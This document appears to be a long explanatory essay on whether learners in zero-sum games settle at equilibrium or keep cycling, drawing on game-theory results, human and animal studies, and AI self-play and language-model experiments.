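In matching pennies, a player whose benchmark payoff is −1 can be content while losing every round. Eventually it tries the other side of its coin, wins, and adopts it. The former winner's payoff drops from 1 to −1, so it becomes watchful, then discontent, and begins to search. Young's theorem doesn't apply here because it requires generic payoffs and an equilibrium in which each player always plays one action, and matching pennies has no such equilibrium. Some zero-sum games have one, including Crandall and Goodrich's first example, but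 such games are rare when players have many actions.

Other work in this tradition concerns players whose interests overlap. *Aspiration Learning in Coordination Games* (2011) proves that, if aspirations adapt slowly enough, players spend nearly all their time coordinating in the ways that have the highest payoffs. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements* (2025) notes that earlier studies had not examined noisy payoffs, but its own stability results are for games that are not zero-sum. Noise matters a great deal in a game like matching pennies because an opponent who randomizes makes every payoff noisy.

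| Work | Result | Zero-sum games covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ray and colleagues | Cooperation most of the time | None |
| Stimpson and Goodrich | Cooperation likely in a social dilemma | None |
| Ross and Chaib-draa | Rest once everyone is satisfied | Those with an outcome that meets both aspirations |
| Young | Equilibrium play | Those with generic payoffs and an equilibrium in single actions |
| Crandall and Goodrich | A minimum average payoff | All, but the minimum can be the worst payoff |

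### A path to equilibrium always exists

Yongacoglu and colleagues use the first sense of satisfied, in which a player is satisfied when it is best-responding. They define a satisficing path as a sequence of strategies in which a player who is best-responding must keep its strategy for the next round, while any other player may switch to any strategy, even a worse one. They prove that in every finite game, with any number of players and from any starting point, some satisficing path reaches a Nash equilibrium in finitely many steps. Foster and Young had already shown this for two players while analyzing a rule called regret testing.

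It helps to make more players unsatisfied. Take matching pennies at (0.7, 0.5), where the first player shows heads 70 per cent of the time and the second shows heads half the time. The first player is satisfied, because every strategy earns it 0, so it has to stay at 0.7. The second player isn't satisfied and may move. Suppose it moves only to 0.4. It is still unsatisfied, because it could gain by going further, and the first player is now unsatisfied too, because its opponent favours tails. Both are free to move, and they can jump together to (0.5, 0.5). If the second player had switched to its best response, tails, it would have been satisfied and had to stay put, and only the first player could have moved next. As long as each player moved straight to a best response like this, they would never both be free to move at once.

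The gap rises from 0.4 to 0.6 and then falls to 0, so the path moves away from equilibrium before reaching it. A rule that shrank the gap in every round would never take this path.

The general proof of Yongacoglu and colleagues works in the same way.

1. As long as some change by the unsatisfied players would leave them all unsatisfied and make another player unsatisfied too, make that change. With n players, this takes at most n − 1 strategy pairs or profiles before it stops.
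2. If everyone is now unsatisfied, everyone may move, so let them all jump to an equilibrium.
3. If some players are still satisfied and no such change can disturb them, there is an equilibrium in which they keep their current strategies. Move the others to it.

Step 3 is hard in general, but the proof for two players is short. Suppose the first player is satisfied at x and stays satisfied whatever the second player does while unsatisfied. Let y* be a best response to x. If the second player mixes y* with any amount of its old, inferior strategy, it is still unsatisfied, so x is a best response to the mixture. As the share of the old strategy shrinks to zero, the mixture approaches y*. Since payoffs change continuously, x is also a best response to y*, so (x, y*) is an equilibrium.

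Even when a path to equilibrium exists, a given learning rule may not follow it. Yongacoglu and colleagues warn that their proof should not be read as a learning algorithm, since an analyst who sees the whole game chooses its steps. Many satisficing paths also never reach equilibrium. In matching pennies, win-stay, lose-shift follows a satisficing path because the winner is best-responding and stays, but play cycles forever because the loser always switches. A path on which no player ever changes strategy is also satisficing, since an unsatisfied player is free to do nothing.

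The theorem does show that keeping a strategy whenever it is a best response never cuts players off from equilibrium, so the unsatisfied players can still find one by random search. Regret testing relies on this: a player keeps its strategy if it came within some tolerance ε of the best it could have earned, and otherwise draws a new one at random. The tolerance is essential. In matching pennies, both players must play exactly even odds at equilibrium, and a random draw from all mixed strategies has no chance of hitting that exactly. With ε = 0.1, about 1 in 100 random pairs of strategies would satisfy both players, and with ε = 0.01, about 1 in 10,000. Each draw also takes many rounds to test, because the players have to estimate from noisy payoffs how well they could have done.

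## Do people and animals cycle in such games?

Theorists devised the learning rules in the previous sections, and real players may follow none of them, so researchers have to watch people play to find out whether they cycle. Counting how often players choose each move isn't enough. Students who choose rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each may have settled at the equilibrium or may be circling it, and only the order of their moves distinguishes the two. *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games* (Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues, 2017) derives a difference that experimenters can look for in that order. Each player's moves stay correlated with that player's earlier moves for longer when players cycle than when play has settled.

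### Students in groups of six

*Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Wang, Xu and Zhou, 2014) reports an experiment with 360 students at Zhejiang University, divided into 60 groups of six. Each group played 300 rounds. A computer paired the six players at random in every round, and each player then saw both actions and their own payoff. A win earned *a* points, a tie 1 and a loss 0, with 12 groups for each of five values of *a*. When *a* is 2, the two players' payoffs always add up to 2, so subtracting 1 from every payoff gives ordinary zero-sum rock-paper-scissors.

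Equal odds are an equilibrium for every a above 1, but Zhou (2016), in *The Rock-Paper-Scissors Game*, explains why a still matters. Suppose a few members of a large group start to favour the same action. When two of them meet, they tie more than a third of the time. Each player gets 1 point for a tie and an average of a/2 points for a decisive round. If a is above 2, the extra ties lower their average score, so they do worse than players who keep to equal odds, and the equilibrium is stable against such changes. If a is below 2, they do better and the equilibrium is unstable. The zero-sum game is the borderline case, a = 2, where favouring an action neither raises nor lowers their average score.

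| Points for a win (a) | Equilibrium | Average net cycles in 300 rounds | Rounds per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Unstable | 9.3 | 32 |
| 2 (zero-sum) | On the border | 8.1 | 37 |
| 4 | Stable | 9.3 | 32 |
| 9 | Stable | 6.6 | 45 |
| 100 | Stable | 5.4 | 56 |

The students' overall choices were 36 per cent rock, 33 per cent paper and 32 per cent scissors, close to the equilibrium. But when Wang and colleagues tracked each group's mix of actions from round to round, they found that on average it rotated from slightly too much rock to slightly too much paper, then to too much scissors and back to rock. This rotation was statistically significant for every value of a, and its speed did not differ significantly between them. It was somewhat faster in the second half of the session, so the groups showed no sign of settling.

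The cycles are faint, though. In the zero-sum version, three of the twelve groups cycled backwards overall, and someone watching a few dozen rounds would probably not have noticed any cycling.

The students' responses to winning and losing explain the rotation. They mostly repeated an action that had just won. After a loss, when a was 2 or more, they most often switched to the action that would have beaten their opponent's last move, so a player whose scissors had lost to rock tended to try paper. This is a loose version of win-stay, lose-shift. When rock is slightly too common in a group, more players win with paper and keep it, while more lose with scissors and many of them switch to paper. Paper then becomes too common, and the same responses move players toward scissors.

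Wang and colleagues put the measured response probabilities into a model of such players. For the zero-sum game, the model predicts 0.026 cycles per round, against 0.027 in the experiment. A model in which players respond only to their own last action, regardless of whether it won or lost, predicts almost no cycling. The first model's close match shows that these simple responses are enough to produce the cycle, even though no player can see what the whole group is doing. It doesn't prove that people follow this rule, because the model's probabilities come from the same experiment.

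One group did settle, but away from the equilibrium. In its game, a was 1.1, and after 72 rounds all six students chose rock every time. Each could have earned 1.1 instead of 1 by switching to paper, but they were already earning more than the 0.7 a round they would have averaged by choosing all three moves with equal odds. Wang and colleagues left this group out of their analysis.

### Adjusting without rounds

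*Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game* (Cason, Friedman and Hopkins, 2013) describes an experiment that came closer to the smooth motion of the replicator dynamics. Players were in groups of eight, and each player's earnings depended on the average mixture of the whole group. They chose a mixture by clicking on a triangle whose corners were the three actions, and colours on the triangle showed what each mixture would earn at that moment.

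The experiment compared two games with the same equilibrium, in which players choose rock and paper with probability 1/4 each and scissors with probability 1/2, and earn 48 points on average. In the stable game, a win earned 30 to 60 points more than a tie, and a loss only 6 to 12 points less. The unstable game reversed these numbers, so losses mattered more. Neither game is zero-sum. In theory, players who move steadily towards their best response reach the equilibrium in the stable game but end up in a permanent triangular loop around it in the unstable one.

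Cason and colleagues ran 11 sessions, in which players changed game or method of adjustment after every five three-minute periods. Under slow adjustment, a player's mixture took ten seconds to move from one corner of the triangle to another, while under instant adjustment it changed instantly. In the other two versions, players chose once every nine seconds, for 20 rounds per period. To count cycles, the researchers drew a line from the equilibrium to the edge of the triangle and recorded how often the group's average crossed it in each direction. The rotation index is 1 if every crossing is forward (rock to paper to scissors) and −1 if every crossing is backward.

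| Game | Adjustment | Forward crossings per period | Backward crossings | Rotation index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Slow | 9.3 | 0.9 | 0.86 |
| Stable | Instant | 24.1 | 5.8 | 0.64 |
| Stable | Rounds, mixtures allowed | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.30 |
| Stable | Rounds, single actions | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.04 |
| Unstable | Slow | 8.3 | 0.0 | 1.00 |
| Unstable | Instant | 30.3 | 1.9 | 0.89 |
| Unstable | Rounds, mixtures allowed | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.78 |
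| Unstable | Rounds, single actions | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.68 |

Every game showed significant rotation except the two stable games played in rounds. With slow adjustment, a group completed a cycle about once every 20 seconds. Cason and colleagues also rearranged the payoffs of the unstable game so that the best responses ran in the opposite direction. The groups' rotation reversed too, with a rotation index of −0.94, which is strong evidence that the players were chasing payoffs.

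The size of the cycles fits the theory less well. With slow adjustment, the typical distance from equilibrium was about 0.21 in the unstable game, about half the 0.43 of the predicted triangle. In the stable game it was about 0.12, although it should have shrunk to zero. Cason and colleagues suggest that players took steps too large for the cycles to die out, much as large steps prevent convergence in the xy game. The distance fell between the first and last period in 22 of the 24 blocks of continuous play in the two main games, so fifteen minutes may have been too short to see where it would end up.

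Most of this cycling would not be visible in the averages. In the stable game with slow adjustment, the players' average mixture was 24 per cent rock, 27 per cent paper and 50 per cent scissors, almost exactly the equilibrium, even though the group kept cycling around it. In the unstable game, the averages did differ from the equilibrium. Players chose paper more often than they would at equilibrium, as the predicted cycle implies. They also earned between 49 and 51 points on average in every version of the unstable game, compared with 48 at equilibrium. As in Shapley's game, both sides can gain from cycling when the total payoff isn't fixed.

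These results seem to conflict with the Zhejiang experiment, where play in rounds did produce cycles in stable games. The length of play may partly explain the difference. At 30 to 40 rounds per cycle, a 20-round period contains only about half a cycle, which is hard to detect. The counting method may also matter. *A Comment on "Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game"* (2013) claims to correct two mathematical mistakes in the original paper, and finds significant cycles in all the versions played in rounds.

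In both experiments, groups cycled, but a group can cycle even if no two of its members are cycling with each other. Cason and colleagues also describe a 2006 experiment by Engle-Warnick and Hopkins that is closer to the theory of two learners, because the same two people played each other throughout. One of its games was zero-sum. It gave some evidence of cycles there too, and some evidence that they were stronger in a game with an unstable equilibrium.

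### Do experts settle?

Economists have looked for equilibrium play in professional sport because athletes have years of practice and much more at stake than students who have an hour or two to learn an unfamiliar game for small prizes. In tennis, the server must choose a side before seeing which way the receiver will lean. Exactly one of them wins the point, so the serve resembles matching pennies with unequal payoffs.

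Walker and Wooders, in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (2001), coded 3,026 first serves from videotapes of ten important men's matches. They grouped the serves by server and by the half of the court from which he served, which gave 40 small games. The tapes showed the direction of each serve and who won the point, but not the receiver's guess, so they could not calculate the equilibrium odds. Instead, they tested two consequences of equilibrium play.

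- **Equal win rates.** At equilibrium a server must win equally often with serves to the left and to the right, since otherwise he should use the better side more.
- **Serial independence.** Each serve's direction must be unrelated to the directions before it. The test counts runs, meaning unbroken strings of serves to the same side. Too many runs mean that a server switches sides too often, and too few that he switches too rarely.

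They ran the same tests on data from Barry O'Neill's laboratory experiment, in which 25 pairs of students played a zero-sum card game 105 times for a nickel a round.

| Players | Test | Cases that fail at the 5 per cent level | Failures expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis professionals (40 games) | Equal win rates | 1 | 2 |
| Tennis professionals (40 games) | Serial independence | 5 | 2 |
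| O'Neill's students (50 players) | Equal win rates | 10 | 2.5 |
| O'Neill's students (50 players) | Serial independence | 15 | 2.5 |

The professionals' win rates fit the equilibrium, but their serves are not independent (p = 0.001 for the 40 games combined), mostly because servers switch sides too often. People who try to act randomly in psychology experiments make the same mistake. Fictitious play shows the opposite pattern, with ever-longer runs of the same action.

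Passing the first test is weaker evidence than it sounds. A server's win rates depend on how often the receiver leans each way, so that is what the test measures. In an example that Walker and Wooders built to resemble their data, the receiver should lean left two thirds of the time. If receivers leaned left only half the time, the server would win 68.5 per cent of points on one side and 61 per cent on the other. The combined test would fail to detect this 42 per cent of the time.

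More data would fix that problem but would not make these two tests a reliable check for cycles. Two players in the four-round cycle of matching pennies would pass both, because each wins equally often with heads and tails and switches about as often as a fair coin would. An analyst would easily detect the cycle by sorting each player's moves by whether the previous move had won. *Equilibrium or Simple Rule at Wimbledon?* studies a broader set of men's, women's and junior tennis matches, in which play passes all of Walker and Wooders's tests. It raises the possibility that serves still depend on earlier serves and on how well they worked.

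### Half a million serves

Electronic ball tracking has since supplied far more data. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, analysed nearly 500,000 serves from over 3,000 matches. Even in a sample this large, men's win rates fit the equilibrium closely. Women's fit less well, because of matches in which the receiver is ranked in the lower half. Both men and women still serve in partly predictable patterns, though higher-ranked men are less predictable. Skill therefore seems to bring both win rates and serve patterns closer to equilibrium, without making serves fully random.

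*Minimax Under Pressure* (2025) disputes even the result for the best men. It covers ten of the strongest servers of 2010 to 2015, distinguishes three serve directions instead of two, and separates points on which the server risks losing his service game from ordinary points. Win rates then differ significantly between directions, and players use their best serves more often under pressure. The differences disappear when the paper pools all the points. It also gives an older example, John McEnroe in the 1980 Wimbledon final. From one side of the court he looked unpredictable overall, serving to Björn Borg's forehand about half the time. But when he was one point from losing the game he was predictable, serving there only 20 per cent of the time.

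This may not be a mistake, because a player has good reason to save the best serve if serves become less effective as the opponent gets used to them. *Minimax Under Pressure* acknowledges that its tests can't rule this out. The tests do reject the idea that professionals treat every point as the same small game, which the earlier tests assumed.

Penalty kicks in football are a similar game, in which the kicker and the goalkeeper each choose a direction. Gauriot and colleagues summarise the two best-known studies. Chiappori, Levitt and Groseclose (2002) examined 459 kicks from the French and Italian leagues, which matched several predictions of equilibrium, for example that kickers choose the centre more often than goalkeepers do. Palacios-Huerta (2003) examined 1,417 kicks and could reject equal scoring rates for only 2 of the 22 kickers who had taken at least 30. Such data can show that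 professionals as a group have learned roughly the right odds. But a kicker rarely meets the same goalkeeper more than a few times, so we can hardly tell from the data whether two players who kept adapting to each other would settle.

### Lizards that rotate

Cycles can also arise without any learning. Male side-blotched lizards in California have orange, blue or yellow throats, and inherit both the colour and a mating strategy. Orange males are aggressive, hold large territories and can displace blue males. Yellow males resemble females, which helps them sneak into orange males' territories. Blue males guard their mates closely and keep yellow males out. In *The rock-paper-scissors game and the evolution of alternative male strategies* (1996), Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively reported that the shares of the three colours rose and fell in turn over six years. Each colour did well when it was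 rare, but once it was common, another began to replace it.

In this cycle, the population changes because some males leave more offspring than others, while each lizard keeps the same strategy. The replicator dynamics originally described this process.

The lizards' game need not be zero-sum, because the payoffs are offspring and their total can vary. If two aggressive males injure each other, both may have fewer offspring without any other male having more. This is possible even though one colour can increase its share of the population only if another colour's share falls. In Zhou's version of rock-paper-scissors, the three actions beat one another in a circle for every a above 1, but the total payoff is constant only when a is exactly 2. Under the replicator dynamics, the swings shrink if a is above 2, grow if it is below 2, and keep their size in the zero-sum case. Six years cover only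 about one turn of the lizards' cycle, which is too little to tell whether the swings are shrinking, growing or keeping their size.

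## Do AI systems trained against each other keep cycling?

In self-play, a program learns a game by playing copies of itself, so its opponent improves whenever it does and nobody has to supply examples of good play. *SPADE* (2026) traces the method back to TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the 1990s, and according to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) it has since produced superhuman play in chess and Go. But a program that trains only against its latest version gets no reward for beating earlier ones. Each round of training changes the same network, so the program can lose old skills as it learns new ones.

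### A winning streak that goes nowhere

Suppose a player in a strategy game has three plans: expand its economy and leave its defences thin, rush the enemy with an early attack, or defend first and grow later. Rushing usually beats expanding, defending usually beats rushing, and expanding usually beats defending because the expander ends up richer. The table gives the row plan's chance of winning.

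| | Against expand | Against rush | Against defend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expand | 50% | 20% | 80% |
| Rush | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Defend | 20% | 80% | 50% |

Version 1 expands. Version 2 trains against it, learns to rush and wins 80 per cent of their games. Version 3 learns to defend and beats version 2 just as often. But version 1 beats version 3, so if version 4 trains only against version 3, it learns to expand again. Each new version wins 80 per cent of its games against the previous one, which looks like steady progress. A single skill rating per version would not reveal the cycle either. Each plan wins half its games on average across the three plans, so all three get the same rating, which wrongly predicts that every match is even.

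Most games mix such cycles with ordinary differences in skill. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues showed in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) how to separate the two in a table of results. A player's skill is its average margin (chance of winning minus chance of losing) against everyone in the table, and the part of each margin that differences in skill don't explain is cyclic. In the example, every margin is 0.6 and entirely cyclic. If each version were also 0.1 more skilled than the one before, version 1 would still beat version 3, by 0.4. If each were 0.4 more skilled, version 3 would beat version 1 by 0.2 and there would be no cycle.

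In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) examined games from tic-tac-toe to StarCraft. They found the most cycling among players of intermediate skill and little among the very weak or the very strong. A program might therefore escape cycles by becoming good enough.

Researchers have since found a cycle in Go that includes a superhuman program. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker against a fixed copy of KataGo, a leading program that had learned by self-play. The attacker won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, but human amateurs can beat the attacker, and KataGo beats the amateurs. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tried three defences, including retraining KataGo against a series of attackers, but newly trained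 attackers defeated all three.

### Keeping the old opponents

One remedy is to keep earlier versions as opponents. In fictitious self-play, each new version trains against all previous ones in equal proportion. This is Brown's fictitious play with a trained network in place of an exact best response. In the example, version 4 would play equally often against the versions that expand, rush and defend. It would gain nothing by going back to expanding, because every plan wins half the time against that mixture.

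As the list of old versions grows, the learner spends more and more games on opponents it beats easily. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* describes a refinement, prioritised fictitious self-play, that picks opponents according to how often the learner beats them. If w is the learner's win rate against a past opponent, the chance of meeting that opponent is proportional to some function f(w).

| Learner's win rate against the opponent | Equal proportions | f(w) = (1 − w)² | f(w) = w(1 − w) |
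|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% of games | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% | 71% | 32% |

The first function concentrates on the hardest opponents and the second on evenly matched ones.

DeepMind used this method for AlphaStar, a StarCraft II program that Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) describe in *Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Its main agents played 35 per cent of their games against themselves and 50 per cent against prioritised past opponents. The rest were mostly against old opponents they could no longer beat. The training league also included exploiters, agents trained only to find weaknesses in the others. AlphaStar was rated above 99.8 per cent of ranked human players.

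*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea on a much smaller scale and counts the cycles directly. It uses a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to evolve programs for Core War, a 1984 game in which two or more programs share the memory of a simulated computer and each tries to make the others crash. In each round, the language model proposes changes to existing programs, and the search keeps the programs that do best against the winners of the last K rounds.

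Kumar and colleagues counted a cycle whenever three winners beat one another in a circle, as expand, rush and defend do. They made 96 runs from different starting programs. When they raised K from 1 to 10, so that each new program faced all the earlier winners, the number of cycles fell by 77 per cent. Over the rounds, the programs also defeated or tied a growing share of human-written programs they had never faced.

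This result measures non-transitivity, which is slightly different from cycling. A circle of three shows that no ranking fits the results, but not that evolution went back to an old strategy. The programs' behaviour did change more slowly in later rounds. Kumar and colleagues partly expected this, because each new opponent makes up a smaller share of a longer history. The averages in fictitious play slow down for the same reason, even while the actions keep switching. If the measured trend continued, full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

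### Generators and discriminators

The best-known oscillations in machine learning came from generative adversarial networks, introduced in 2014. One network, the generator, produces artificial data such as images, and another, the discriminator, tries to distinguish it from real data, so each improves by making the other fail.

*Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (Metz, Poole and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated this cycling with a simple example. The real data were points in eight clusters arranged in a ring, so a good generator would have covered all eight. An ordinary generator put nearly all its points in a single cluster. Once the discriminator had learned to reject that cluster, the generator moved to another, and it kept moving around the ring without ever settling.

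Several remedies resemble those for small games. Flokas and colleagues mention optimistic steps and averaging over time, both of which improved results in practice. In *The GAN Is Dead; Long Live the GAN!* (2024), Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues added a penalty to the training objective and proved that training then converges if it starts close enough to equilibrium. By then most image generation had moved to diffusion models, which avoid the problem because they learn to remove noise from images and need no opponent.

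### Stratego

In the board game Stratego, players hide the identity of their pieces, so a predictable player is easy to exploit. Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program called DeepNash with regularised self-play, which penalises departures from a moving reference strategy. In small games, this method brings the players' current strategies to equilibrium. DeepNash won 84 per cent of its games against expert humans on an online platform and reached the all-time top three there.

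Nobody knows how close DeepNash came to equilibrium, because Stratego is far too large for anyone to compute the gap. A program can beat every opponent it meets and still have a weakness that nobody has looked for, as KataGo did. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) have since built a much stronger program than DeepNash. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* reports that it plays far above the best humans and cost a few thousand dollars to train. These results are also evidence of playing strength and don't show how close the program is to equilibrium.

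Games small enough to check give better evidence on whether play settles. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, wrote software that computes exactly how exploitable a strategy is in four fairly large games. Over more than 5,000 training runs, they found no evidence that methods built on fictitious play and similar theory did better than ordinary policy gradients, which raise the probability of actions that led to good results. Policy gradient methods usually include a bonus for randomness, which acts much like the forgetting that stabilises play in matching pennies. I therefore don't think the result shows that unregularised self-play is safe from cycling.

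### Language models at matching pennies

Language models choose each word by a random draw, so they might seem well suited to mixed strategies. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested six recent models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, in a one-round version of matching pennies. The first player's prize for one of the two matching outcomes was k times a base amount. In equilibrium, the first player chooses heads or tails with equal probability whatever k is, because those odds depend only on the second player's prizes.

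With k at 8, the models chose the action with the big prize 95 to 99.7 per cent of the time when they could reason first. Human subjects in an earlier experiment had chosen it 96 per cent of the time. With Foster's prizes, an opponent who simply avoided the match would earn about 30 per cent more than at equilibrium. (The prizes add up to a constant only when k is 2, so the other versions are not zero-sum, but one player still wants to match and the other to differ.)

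Foster read a sample of the models' reasoning. In every sampled reply from Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, the model worked out the equilibrium odds correctly and then argued for a single action. The mistake is understandable, because randomising does not raise a player's own payoff at equilibrium.

When Foster gave the models a random number generator, Haiku and Luna became hard to exploit. An opponent could still earn 4 to 14 per cent more than its equilibrium payoff against the other four, some of which often didn't use the generator.

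One-round games can't show cycles, but Foster also asked the models to choose between two actions with even odds ten times in a row, showing them their earlier choices. Five of the six models switched actions 80 to 99 per cent of the time, compared with half the time for a fair coin. If those five played matching pennies this way, an opponent who always bet on a switch would win the same share of rounds. All 48 of Gemma's sequences contained exactly five of each action, although only about 12 should have by chance.

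Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had models play each other for 50 rounds of matching pennies. They used four older open models from the Llama and Qwen families, and the prompt stated the equilibrium odds. When asked for an action without any reasoning, the three larger models used each side almost exactly half the time, but by alternating. In some games where the models always gave their most likely answer, one player won every round even though both used each side exactly half the time.

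The four-round cycle of best-responding players has the same frequencies, but each player wins half the time because the loser keeps reacting. A model that keeps alternating while it loses every round isn't reacting at all. These models' constant movement came from habit and had little to do with learning against an opponent.

### Responding to wins and losses

Language models playing rock-paper-scissors show some signs of the responses that made students rotate. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) had six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1, play one another for 50 rounds at a time. They used a constant-sum version whose equilibrium is to play paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each. In 63 of 126 model runs, the next action depended significantly on whether the last round was a win, a loss or a tie, compared with 36 of 90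 human players.

The model fitted to the students showed that dependence on the last outcome is enough to produce cycles in a group. Zheng and colleagues tested for this dependence but did not count rotations, so any cycling here is an inference.

The models also played two simple bots. One repeated its action after a win and, after a loss, switched to the action that beats the one it had just played. Against this bot, the models won an average of 4.5 more rounds than they lost, compared with 2.0 for humans. The other bot followed a less natural rule. It kept its action after a loss and, after a win, switched to the action that its last one would have beaten. Humans beat this bot by 6.4 rounds, but the models lost to it by 6.4. So the models seem to have handled a familiar human habit well but failed to learn an unfamiliar one in 50 rounds.

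More recent models are better at learning an opponent's habits. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026), four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1, played 300-round games against 15 bots with exploitable patterns. The strongest models won more often than humans. The researchers then searched for short programs that predicted each player's moves, and the best program for Gemini 2.5 Pro modeled the opponent in more detail than the best one for humans.

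This experiment can't show cycling between learners either, since every opponent was a bot. But it makes cycling between two such models more plausible than it was for the older ones, because a player has to notice its opponent's habits before it can adapt to them.

### Language models trained by self-play

All the models in those matches had fixed weights and could adapt only through the record of play in their prompts. In self-play training, the weights change. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models on tic-tac-toe, a small form of poker and a negotiation game, with each model playing both sides. After 400 training steps, Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight reasoning tests rose from 34.0 to 44.5 per cent, although the training included no such questions.

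In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write new zero-sum games, bringing the number of game families to 29. Imitating a larger model's games first raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average on 13 tests from 45.5 to 62.5. Self-play then raised it to 64.9, so most of the gain came from imitation.

In both methods the model always plays against its current version, the same setup that led version 4 back to expanding. Math test scores don't show whether these models also returned to earlier strategies, and neither does a model's average result against itself, which is zero by definition. To find out, researchers would have to save earlier versions and play them against later ones, as Kumar and colleagues did with their Core War programs.

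Training can also go wrong without cycling. Liu and colleagues normally compare each result with the model's usual result in the same role, because moving first is often an advantage. Without this correction, their models stopped writing out any reasoning after about 200 training steps.

### Cycles outside the laboratory

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Hammond, Chan and colleagues, published by the Cooperative AI Foundation in 2025, lists seven factors that could make groups of AI systems dangerous. One is destabilising dynamics, which includes feedback loops, cyclic behaviour and chaos. The report's main example from deployed systems is the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading programs reacted to one another's sales and American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes.

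In the crash, a feedback loop drove prices in one direction before they came back, and the trading programs mostly followed preset rules, so it provides little evidence about learners that circle an equilibrium. For cyclic and chaotic behaviour, Hammond and colleagues rely on theory and simulations like those described in earlier sections. Their warning is reasonable, but it is a prediction based on models, and they document no case of deployed AI systems cycling because they were learning from each other.

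### How far the theorems carry over

Most of the theorems about cycling and settling don't cover neural networks, which set their probabilities indirectly, through millions of weights. Flokas and colleagues proved for a simplified case that cycles can persist when probabilities are set indirectly. They also showed that the average over time sometimes still recovers the equilibrium. But whether a training run can reach the equilibrium at all depends on the starting weights.

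For example, suppose a network in matching pennies starts in a region where small changes to its weights can raise its probability of showing heads to 0.4 but no further. Its opponent learns to show heads almost always. The network would gain by showing heads more often, but no small change to its weights achieves that, so it stops at 0.4. The gap is then close to 1.2, but someone who saw only that training had stopped could mistake this for an equilibrium.

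Even when the average strategies converge, a developer usually keeps only the final network. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) warns that the final strategy can be far more exploitable than the average, as it is in fictitious play on matching pennies. Averaging the weights of old versions doesn't solve this, because the resulting network may not play the average strategy. To play it, the developer would have to keep the old versions and pick one at random for each game, or train another network to imitate the mixture.

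*Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) shows that play can be chaotic in very small games even when swap regret falls at the best possible rate.

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) proves that language-model agents in a repeated game eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium if they update their beliefs correctly and learn to best-respond. Models that kept alternating through 50 losing rounds had not learned to best-respond within those rounds.

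The pessimistic theorems also describe only what happens eventually, and real training runs end when the money runs out, perhaps long before play returns. In the xy game with a step size of 0.001, one circuit takes 6,283 rounds, so a run of 400 steps covers about 6 per cent of it. A plot of that run would show a smooth curve heading in roughly one direction, with no sign that it would circle back.

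## What does endless adjustment gain or cost an agent that always seeks improvement?

A learner that circles may return to where it began, so any benefit has to come from what it earned on the way. In matching pennies a short calculation gives the amount. Under the replicator dynamics, where x and y are the players' probabilities of heads and u = (2x − 1)(2y − 1) is the first player's payoff,

d/dt ln[x(1 − x)] = −2(2x − 1)(2y − 1) = −2u.

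The first player's total payoff between any two moments is therefore minus half the change in ln[x(1 − x)]. After a full circuit, x returns to its starting value, so the total is exactly zero. The second player's total is also zero, so each player's average payoff over the circuit equals the value of the game.

On the circuit that starts at (0.7, 0.5), the first player loses a total of 0.087 in the first quarter and wins it back in the second. The same happens in the other half, so the player's average payoff is zero. On the wider circuit that starts at (0.99, 0.5), the loss and recovery are each 1.61, and the average is still zero.

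The player makes no mistakes along the way, at least by its own standard. Its payoff changes at the rate

du/dt = 4x(1 − x)(2y − 1)² − 4y(1 − y)(2x − 1)².

The first term is the effect of the player's own moves and is never negative, while the second is the effect of the opponent's moves and is never positive. Each step the first player takes is an improvement against the opponent's current strategy. Over the circuit from (0.7, 0.5), these steps raise its payoff by 0.51 in total, but the opponent's moves lower it by the same amount.

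In other zero-sum games the players may never return exactly to where they started, but their average payoffs still approach the value of the game, because both players' average regret over time goes to zero. These models have no penalty for changing strategy. If there were one, two circling players would do worse than two who stayed at the equilibrium.

### Why moving can still be right

If the first player stays at 0.7 while the second keeps learning, the second shifts steadily towards tails, and the first loses 1.94 over the 6.56 time units of one circuit. The first player would have lost nothing if it had kept adjusting, so adjustment protects it from a lasting loss but brings it no lasting gain.

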